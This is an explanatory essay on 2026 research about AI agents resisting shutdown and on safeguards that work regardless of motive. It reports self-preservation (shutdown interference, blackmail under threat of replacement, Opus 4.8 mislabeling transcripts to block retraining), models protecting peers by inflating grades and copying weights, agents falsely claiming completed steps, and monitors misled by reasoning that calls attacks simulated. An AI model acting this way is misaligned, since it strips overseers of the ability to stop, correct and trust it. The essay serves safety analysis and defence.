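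The hot mess theory explains the details of the incidents better than it explains their direction. Agents attacked a company without knowing how the attack would help, and Mythos 5 contradicted itself under questioning. The incidents at both companies also began with ordinary engineering faults, as in an industrial accident. But Mythos 5 failed in 82% of runs of the simulated exercise. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model with that failure rate can't have an error-incoherence above 0.18, so most of its failure there was systematic.

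The measure is valid only for separate attempts, so it doesn't apply to the agents at Hugging Face, which were reading one another's messages, even though their rate of more than 90% looks even more systematic. Their communication is also a problem for Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance that inconsistent copies would find a long conspiracy difficult. Agents with different tasks settled on common projects within about a day on the message board, which suggests that copies that start with different aims may not keep them once they can talk to each other.

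The grader account explains the incidents best. It predicts that a model will work hard to satisfy whatever it thinks is scoring it, and OpenAI's agents did so for a check that existed only in their reasoning. Anthropic also found experimental support for this account in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which honest success was impossible and other agents had left notes on how to proceed. Eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. One simplified simulation can't prove what happened at OpenAI, but the behaviour did change when Anthropic changed the suspected cause.

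A habit of pleasing graders doesn't explain why an agent would help strangers pass their tests. The character account suggests that an agent that finds a board full of comrades facing the same unfair exam may continue the story as a loyal comrade would. The transcripts do show agents expressing joy at finding each other and talking solemnly of sacrifice. But OpenAI's training in collaboration could have produced the same behaviour without any character being involved. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, so OpenAI could test this by giving it the same impossible tasks and the same board, with the messages rewritten as dry technical notes. If Sol volunteered just as often, comradeship probably wouldn't be the reason it helps.

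## Whether models resist being shut down, and why

Some of the agents in the 2026 incidents gave up their own runs. In laboratory tests, other models have kept going after being told to stop, sometimes by interfering with the shutdown mechanism. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about the cause and how much it matters.

### Arithmetic problems and a warning

The largest set of experiments comes from Palisade Research. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a list of mathematics problems, using a command to request the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model that complied would send the request and go offline with its task unfinished, while one that managed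 to answer further problems counted as resisting.

As Thorstad summarises the results, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. This is not very surprising, since their only instruction was to finish the task. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the message said that shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

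Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which the model reads before the user's message. This was unexpected because companies generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly instructed not to. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% in follow-up tests.

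### Which instruction came first

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were unsure which instruction took precedence. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. A model passed only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, so one that looked around first and then complied counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

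| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. It also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a puzzle and part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of the failures that followed an advance instruction to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time also in the last three versions, over 500 runs.

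If a drive to survive had caused the resistance, the threat of being wiped should have brought some of it back. Zero cases in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, but not with a strong drive. But the new wording changed two things at once. It ranked the instructions, and it described what complying looked like, because Gemini had sometimes sent no command, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

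A small independent check is consistent with this result. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot repeated Palisade's test with o4-mini, 100 times for each wording. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instruction and in none with DeepMind's. With only 100 runs, the true rate under DeepMind's wording could still be about 3%.

Palisade's researchers answered that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science. They think reinforcement learning most likely taught some models to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions, which is close to the grader habit. In Google DeepMind's own test, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, so an instruction that seems clear to one team of experts may not be clear enough for a model.

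In the discussion below DeepMind's post, a commenter and one of the investigators disagreed about how ambiguous the original instruction was. The commenter compared it to telling a person taking a mathematics quiz to let anyone who asks take their pen. Nobody would respond by hiding the pen. The investigator compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that this was part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning supports the escape room comparison. But real work also contains sudden, odd messages, and an agent that mistakes them for puzzles will be hard to stop.

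Neither team considers a survival drive the best explanation, although a weak one remains possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SurvAIval* that, in Palisade's tests, models that already resisted shutdown did so modestly more often when told they would never run again.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In Anthropic's best-known experiment, a model read fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Anthropic ran the test 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek R1 in 79%.

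These rates depend heavily on the prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a later study in which Hopman and colleagues removed one line from the prompt. The line asked the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Without it, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The line doesn't mention blackmail, but it encourages the model to treat its shutdown as a problem to solve, and most of the blackmail depended on it. The remaining 18% would still be unacceptable in a product.

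Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the models' written concern for their own survival caused them to blackmail. The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models, not Claude, and collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. For each sentence, they reran the model 100 times from that point to see how the outcome changed. A model often repeats a deleted idea a few lines later, so they kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing.

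Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The effect was comparable to a blackmail rate moving from 50% to 52–54%. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect. The statements about survival therefore look like justifications added to a decision that had other causes.

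However, Macar and colleagues removed sentences from the reasoning and left the threat in the emails. A threat could influence a model that doesn't write about it, just as a hint can change an answer that never mentions the hint. Studies that varied the threat itself had conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated covert scheming in one model with one prompt, while in another study a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents broke rules. They also report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the scenario was genuine (55.1% of runs) than when it wrote that someone was testing it (6.5%), so it would be wrong to dismiss the behaviour as a performance for testers.

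Anthropic has since trained this behaviour away, at least in this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on it. The company settled on training examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, rather than the AI, so the models didn't simply practise the test. Still, the scenario is now famous, and a model that recognises it may behave better than it otherwise would.

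### Protecting other models

Computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models also protect each other, a behavior they call peer preservation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes their study of seven models, including GPT-5.2, two Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5. At a fictional company, a model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained that model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the prompt contained no instruction to prevent this. The first model learned about the other model and their past interactions from documents.

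All seven models sometimes protected a peer model, for example by inflating its grades. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash blocked the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Models also protected peers they had clashed with, but less often. Gemini 3 Pro blocked its own shutdown more often when it had a peer, 31% of the time on average compared with 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, calling it unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

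Unlike the prompts in the earlier blackmail tests, these didn't stress the importance of any goal, so Hopman and colleagues' explanation doesn't easily apply. The team lists several others, including role-play, patterns copied from training text, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve models. The study can't distinguish between them, mainly because it lacks a comparison. Dawn Song, who led it, told Kahn that the team had not yet tested whether models would do the same for human employees facing dismissal. If they would, the behaviour would have little to do with solidarity among AIs, and Haiku's demand for an appeal does sound like something a person might say on behalf of a colleague.

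The most extreme rates came from Gemini models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats test scenarios as puzzles with an unconventional solution, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, on retraining. They gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clearly refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The models only had to label whether it had followed the instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, compared with 3.3% when told that the wrong label would be used this way.

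Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have caused the difference. Some models gave the wrong label even when they could decline to answer. Models from other companies gave wrong labels much less often, with error rates between 1% and 15%, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Opus 4.8 was protecting a way of behaving, which it could do without caring whether any particular model kept running.

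### Tests on models from 2026

*ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on ordinary software work. It inserts a request to stop into recorded sessions of coding agents and records what the model does next. The 63,000 tests cover every combination of seven models, 150 sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions in the session. The agents could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator. With that check available, they failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

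Without the check, an agent has to guess whether a request is genuine. The study therefore also planted false requests in files that the agents read, where the right response was to keep working. The results for one set of tasks were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a false request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
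| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of what looks like resistance in Fable 5 may be caution about impostors, since it also ignored nearly all the false requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to obey false requests, so an attacker could have stopped it easily. But doubt about who sent the request can't explain every failure. In the sessions recorded from real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was valid, though these cases were fewer than 1% of all tests in that set. The reasons agents gave in the study included putting the task first and being nearly finished.

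Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates in November, using a different kind of test. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as handing its work to a replacement or giving up computing power. Across 15 models, agents acted to protect their position in 26.4% of runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always stopped when ordered to in *ShutdownMod*. Models seem to follow a direct order to stop much more readily than they give up their position when left to handle the decision themselves.

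The 26.4% includes some mild behaviour, such as arguing openly for an alternative or handing the decision back to the person, which many supervisors would welcome. But in 70% of all the cases in that figure, or about 18% of all runs, the outcome the person needed did not happen.

The scenarios also give the best evidence so far that an agent's own fate can affect whether it resists. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when they faced deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction instead. Replacing deletion with restriction was the only change that reduced cases where agents cited what would happen to them, while four other changes reduced cases where they cited the task. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent, and a model may give a false reason, but the fact that different changes reduced each kind of reason suggests at least two causes.

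Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ widely between tests. Faisal (2026), writing for the technology site Paktechstan, says the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI reported in November that the model interfered with shutdown in 40% of relevant tests run without added guardrails. DeepSeek had paid for the audit but had no say over the findings. In *ShutdownMod*, a model of the same name failed to stop in less than 10% of tests with a signature check. Both sets of tests were scripted, so neither figure is the rate in everyday use.

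### Failing to stop without any wish to continue

An agent can also keep going when nothing in it favours continuing. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that repeatedly announced it was done and kept replying. As *The Law of Stop* explains, a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. So if the program passes every new message to the model and requests a reply, the agent doesn't stop when the model writes "I'm finished".

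Other failures of this kind occur because the agent responds in the wrong form. Among the agents that failed to stop in the sessions from real developers, 18.5% had agreed to stop but sent the command for postponing. Some agents read the request as a deadline. When Kimi K3 was told that its budget was nearly used up and that it must stop immediately, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". When there was no signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent kept working without refusing or asking for more time.

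Agents can also appear to comply when they haven't. In 43% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent promised to take a step, or claimed to have taken it, but the log showed that it never did. Some of these agents may have been deceptive and others merely careless. An operator who reads only the conversation would miss both kinds of failure.

### Does the cause matter?

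Song argues that the practical implications of peer preservation are the same whatever causes it. A commenter on DeepMind's post similarly argues that an agent can resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive, because in each new session it can work out that being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task. This is the theoretical incentive to avoid shutdown, and it applies even if the user set the goal a minute earlier.

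The investigator who replied to him sees a large difference between a goal that a model receives in its prompt and one that it carries from session to session. If an instruction to put shutdown first reliably works, people can add such limits to any task, but a model with a goal of its own might ignore the instruction. DeepMind's team therefore treats its results as evidence of accident risk, not of a model pursuing its own agenda.

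The commenter replied that such sentences fix only the problems people have thought of. He predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance. The investigator agreed, saying that the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. That concession weakens the case for relying on wording, since people are most likely to need an off switch in strange situations. More generally, as *The Law of Stop* points out, a model treats any instruction, however firmly phrased, as only "another consideration".

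Song and the commenter are right that the reason an agent keeps running doesn't matter at the moment of stopping. If an operator tries to stop 1,000 agents and 5% ignore the request, 50 are still running, and the reason makes no difference to the damage they do in the next minute. But choosing what to repair afterwards depends on the cause, as DeepMind's investigators argue. On the tasks in the table, Fable 5's failures fell from 23% to zero with a signature check, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's did not fall, although on another set of coding tasks DeepSeek's fell from 16% to 3.6%. The check came with extra instructions and reminders, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, a remedy that works for one model may do little for another on the same tasks, and a company that doesn't know the cause could easily choose the wrong one.

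Knowing why a model resists shutdown also helps predict when it will resist again. A model that resists in order to finish its task should stop without resisting once the task is done, as all three models did in DeepMind's last test, but one that resists in order to keep running should still resist. On current evidence, unfinished tasks and unclear instructions explain most of the resistance, and self-preservation explains a smaller part.

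That evidence comes almost entirely from goals that researchers put in the prompt. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the shutdown request would also get a perfect score on *ShutdownMod*. A case at OpenAI is closer to that possibility. According to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, an internal model working as a research assistant read in a staff conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea, left handover notes and warned the researchers about the interruption. After they gave it a missing access key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at the company, did not consider this behavior misaligned, but said that a model that thinks about shutdown and prepares for it could make other incidents more serious.

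## Safeguards that work without knowing the motive

A company usually has to decide how to supervise an agent before anyone knows why agents like it misbehave. Many proposed remedies address only one possible cause. Averaging several attempts helps if the errors vary from one attempt to the next. Thornley's training helps if the system has stable preferences about how long it runs, and better graders help if it has learned to please its graders. A company that chooses one of these but misjudges the cause gets little protection. Other safeguards limit what a system can do regardless of its motive, but a single flaw can still make several of them fail.

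### Repeating a check

Suppose three checkers each judge whether an agent's work is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra checkers add nothing. Repetition therefore helps against random failure but not systematic failure. It can even make errors more common. If each checker independently gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

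Companies often use different models as checkers, hoping that they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of texts. The models had to decide whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth:

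effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges like these could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. People also disagreed about many of the texts, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

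In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but a company that checks its models two at a time will probably underestimate how often they all fail together. Using more accurate models may not help, because they share more of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

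Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept a false claim at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept it at this rate:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the rate at which both are wrong on the same case (the joint rate) is 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors. Choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce the joint rate in this example from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the experiments, choosing different families made little difference to the joint rate, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal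 activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A company choosing a second checker should therefore check its accuracy before considering who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a simple test that needs no answer key. The tester asks a model whether 61 is smaller than 72, then whether it is larger. A model that says yes both times must be wrong once. But the test finds only contradictions, so a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards will pass.

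### Several barriers in a row

A barrier differs from a vote because one working barrier is enough to stop a harmful action. If three barriers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If a tenth of each barrier's misses instead have a common cause, that cause lets 1% of harmful actions past all three. Each barrier separately misses another 9%, so the total is about 1% + 0.09³, or 1.1%.

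| Number of barriers | Harmful actions that get through if misses are independent | If a tenth of the misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If the barriers can all fail from a common cause, adding a fourth barely helps. Halving the probability of that cause would help much more, lowering the failure rate with three barriers to about 0.6%.

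*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods of making models safe through training and design. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. The paper compares seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Methods that fit easily into today's training, such as learning from human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model learned a different lesson from the one intended, as the CoinRun agent did. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it gives a company reason to doubt that another round of similar training adds an independent safeguard.

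The three views of failure suggest different causes that could defeat several safeguards at once. If failures are mostly accidents, the shared cause is probably an ordinary engineering fault, such as an error in a network setting that several safeguards rely on. If a system has a stable wrong goal, the goal itself would be the shared cause, because it could lead the system to behave well in tests, mislead its monitor and search for gaps in its containment. If a model works to satisfy graders or plays a part, a single belief such as "this is only an exercise" could defeat both its own restraint and a monitor that reads its reasoning.

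### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent without a network connection can't reach outside systems over the network, whether it is confused or hostile. After investigating its own incident in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

In Anthropic's four incidents of 2026, a configuration error left the internet connection open. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. An engineer could have found the error by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run. Reading the models' instructions could not have revealed it, because whoever wrote them believed there was no connection.

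All four exercises came from one supplier, so a single error could defeat the isolation of many tests at once. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement by Irregular, which tests models for leading laboratories, describes the same kind of fault, in which internet access was unintentionally left available. Finding the affected runs was also difficult. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on AI agents and missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

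AISI, by contrast, had left the connection open on purpose, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Checking the configuration would only have confirmed that the connection was open. The test did not follow the principle of least access, which holds that a system should be able to reach only what its task requires. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of them around the start of October.

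Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks such measures can't succeed alone. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls concentrating only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes. This is a good objection, because although containment can work whatever an agent's motive, how long it holds depends on how hard the agent tries to escape and what tools it has. Containment is still worth improving first, because companies can already check network connections but not yet an agent's motives.

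### Approving what nobody can undo

Most useful agents need some access, so containment can't cover everything they do. A company can also require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Requiring approval for every action would make the agent pointless, so the best candidates are actions that nobody can reverse, such as paying a stranger, publishing software or deleting the only copy of a file. Engineers can list these actions if they know what each one does, even if they don't know why an agent might take it. They can shorten the list by making more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

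A hold on an agent's action must be outside the agent's control. If a bank won't release a payment without a second signature, the payment waits even if the agent is confused or dishonest. An instruction to ask first relies on the agent's judgement, which is in doubt. The person who approves the action also needs information from a source other than the agent. A manager who reads only the agent's description, "routine removal of duplicate files", will repeat its mistake or believe its lie, so the approval won't be an independent check.

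Anthropic's coding product has an automatic version of this safeguard. In its auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) checks each action that the user's rules don't already allow. After three denials in a row, the product prompts the user. Anthropic later ran three of its incidents through the classifier and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's.

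If denials fell at random, the three in a row that bring in a person would take about 7 actions on average at a denial rate of 66%, and about 3,100 at 7%. In practice denials come in clusters, because Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar, which the classifier denied again. A user would therefore probably have been asked sooner. The research model's attack looked much like a normal exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block normal exercises. An approval step that relies on another program to detect something odd is weakest when harm looks like ordinary work. Holding a fixed list of actions for approval avoids that weakness, but it covers only the actions that someone thought to list.

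### What a monitor can miss

Monitoring is useful whichever of the three views is correct. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that it can reveal mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Because it is typically another advanced model, it may share the agent's errors, like the judges in Kohli's panel.

What the agent writes may also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, which reads records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

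At least one monitor should still see the model's reasoning. The same monitor would have caught the research model's attack only because that model's reasoning described the harm its actions had caused. The actions and results alone raised no alarm. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flagged 2% of harmless actions, independently of the other, together they would flag almost 4%.

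Other layers would have done better on the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. It also found that the classifiers that guard its public models against hacking misuse would have stopped all three incidents it tested, and auto mode would have stopped two. These results are encouraging, but they come from tests run afterwards, when Anthropic knew what the attacks looked like. None of these layers was protecting the exercises at the time. Companies normally switch off the hacking classifiers for such exercises because the classifiers would also block the permitted work.

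In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. The researchers warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make monitoring harder.

Monitoring is also losing some of the model features it depends on. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that existing methods largely worked, but relied on features of current models that might not last. It identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since tracked many of those features in models before release, and in December their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*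 reported that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

Monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, partly because models can do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning contains when told to, though AISI gave no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

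The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring an agent's actions alone would be enough to prevent harm. It should be enough when the harmful steps are obvious, such as deleting a database. It is much less likely to be enough when each step looks like normal work and only the purpose is wrong, and losing readable reasoning would matter most in those cases.

### Why tests before release miss failures

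Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Each condition is easy to imagine on its own, but testers would have had to think of combining them.

More tests of the usual kind would probably not have helped. Suppose a dangerous combination of conditions arises in one session in 100,000, and the model does serious harm in 80% of those sessions. Testers who try 10,000 typical sessions have about an 8% chance of seeing the harm at least once. After release, a company that runs a million sessions a day should expect eight cases a day.

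The tests also gave little warning of the effect of leaving out the training tasks that rewarded accepting failure. The version of Mythos 5 trained without those tasks scored slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Measuring biased reasoning across training runs showed a clearer difference, but Anthropic only started doing this after the incidents.

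Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes the results harder to interpret, because a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it wrote that someone was testing it, so the test could have made it look safer than it was. In the simulated exercise based on Mythos 5's attack, the model did serious harm only when it described at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. The test could therefore exaggerate the danger if the model would have stopped in a setting it recognised as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues advise testers to still treat such behaviour as important evidence. That seems right, since Mythos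 5 gave the same excuse when its targets were real.

A bad result before release is thus a good reason to hold a model back, but a good one does little to justify removing other barriers. AISI saw why these barriers matter in a test that someone had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually set off an alert in AISI's security systems, which were separate from the test. The model did no damage.

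### Normal accidents and unsafe actions

Engineers faced unforeseen failures long before language models existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody anticipates, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity.

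Much of the Hugging Face attack fits this description. Impossible tasks, an unintended way for agents to exchange messages and a false belief about a scorer might each have done little harm alone. Anthropic's monitor also shows how a safeguard can add a new kind of failure, because it read the model's reasoning and so could be influenced by the model's excuses. But Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and it is easy to call a system too complex after it has failed. Anthropic's incidents can be explained more simply, because a simple test would have found the open connection.

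Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful about prevention. She treats accidents as failures to control a system, including its software, machines and people, and with John Thomas she developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. They map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives, and then ask how every command could be unsafe. For permission to delete a company's files, the answers might be:

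| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | A manager approves deleting the only copy |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Private data stays online after a leak |
| It comes at the wrong time | Approval arrives before the backup has finished |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Permission for one folder stays valid all week |

Each answer becomes a rule, such as "the storage system must refuse to delete a file until it has confirmed that a second copy exists". The analysts then look for causes, but the rule also covers causes they never think of. It works equally well against a programming error, a tired manager and an agent hiding a goal. For a cybersecurity exercise, the unsafe command would be starting a run while the outside network is reachable, and a rule against it would not require anyone to predict what a model might do there.

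*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario for supervising an AI system. The analysis produced a list of unsafe commands and found causes that a less structured one might miss. This is evidence that STPA finds more hazards, but nobody has yet shown that AI companies using it have fewer accidents.

### When the system adapts

An agent can look for ways around a safeguard, which a mechanical part such as a pressure valve can't do. Both theories allow for people who take shortcuts around safety rules, but an agent can try far more often than a person. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 different attempts to do something forbidden, and three independent barriers together miss 0.1% of attempts. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 63%. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted well over 1,000 actions, so 1,000 attempts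 is plausible.

A limit on attempts helps more than another barrier would. If the software ends the run after three blocked attempts, the chance that one gets through falls to 0.3%. The limit works whatever the motive, since a confused agent that keeps getting blocked isn't doing useful work either. It will also end some harmless runs, which is acceptable when the forbidden action is serious.

Models also adapt through training. If a company penalises whatever a monitor catches, the monitor will end up catching little, whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has only learned to avoid being caught. Keeping at least one monitor out of training preserves an independent check, provided that engineers don't keep adjusting the training until that monitor stops flagging anything too.

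Perrow's pessimism about preventing accidents also applies to a system with a persistent agent in it, but his explanation understates the danger. Several faults may take years to coincide by chance, while a persistent agent can find the combination in an afternoon. His remedy of looser coupling still helps, because delays, small spending limits and fewer shared credentials slow an agent down and limit the damage even if nobody knows what it will try.

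Leveson's method carries over better because its rules don't depend on what causes an unsafe action, including an agent's motive. It has two weaknesses when the system adapts. A list of unsafe actions can leave out something harmful, and an agent that keeps searching may find it. Engineers can reduce this risk by allowing only listed actions, though this makes the system somewhat less useful. The method also relies on controllers receiving accurate information, and OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own records. The readings that trigger a safeguard must therefore come from equipment the agent can't change.

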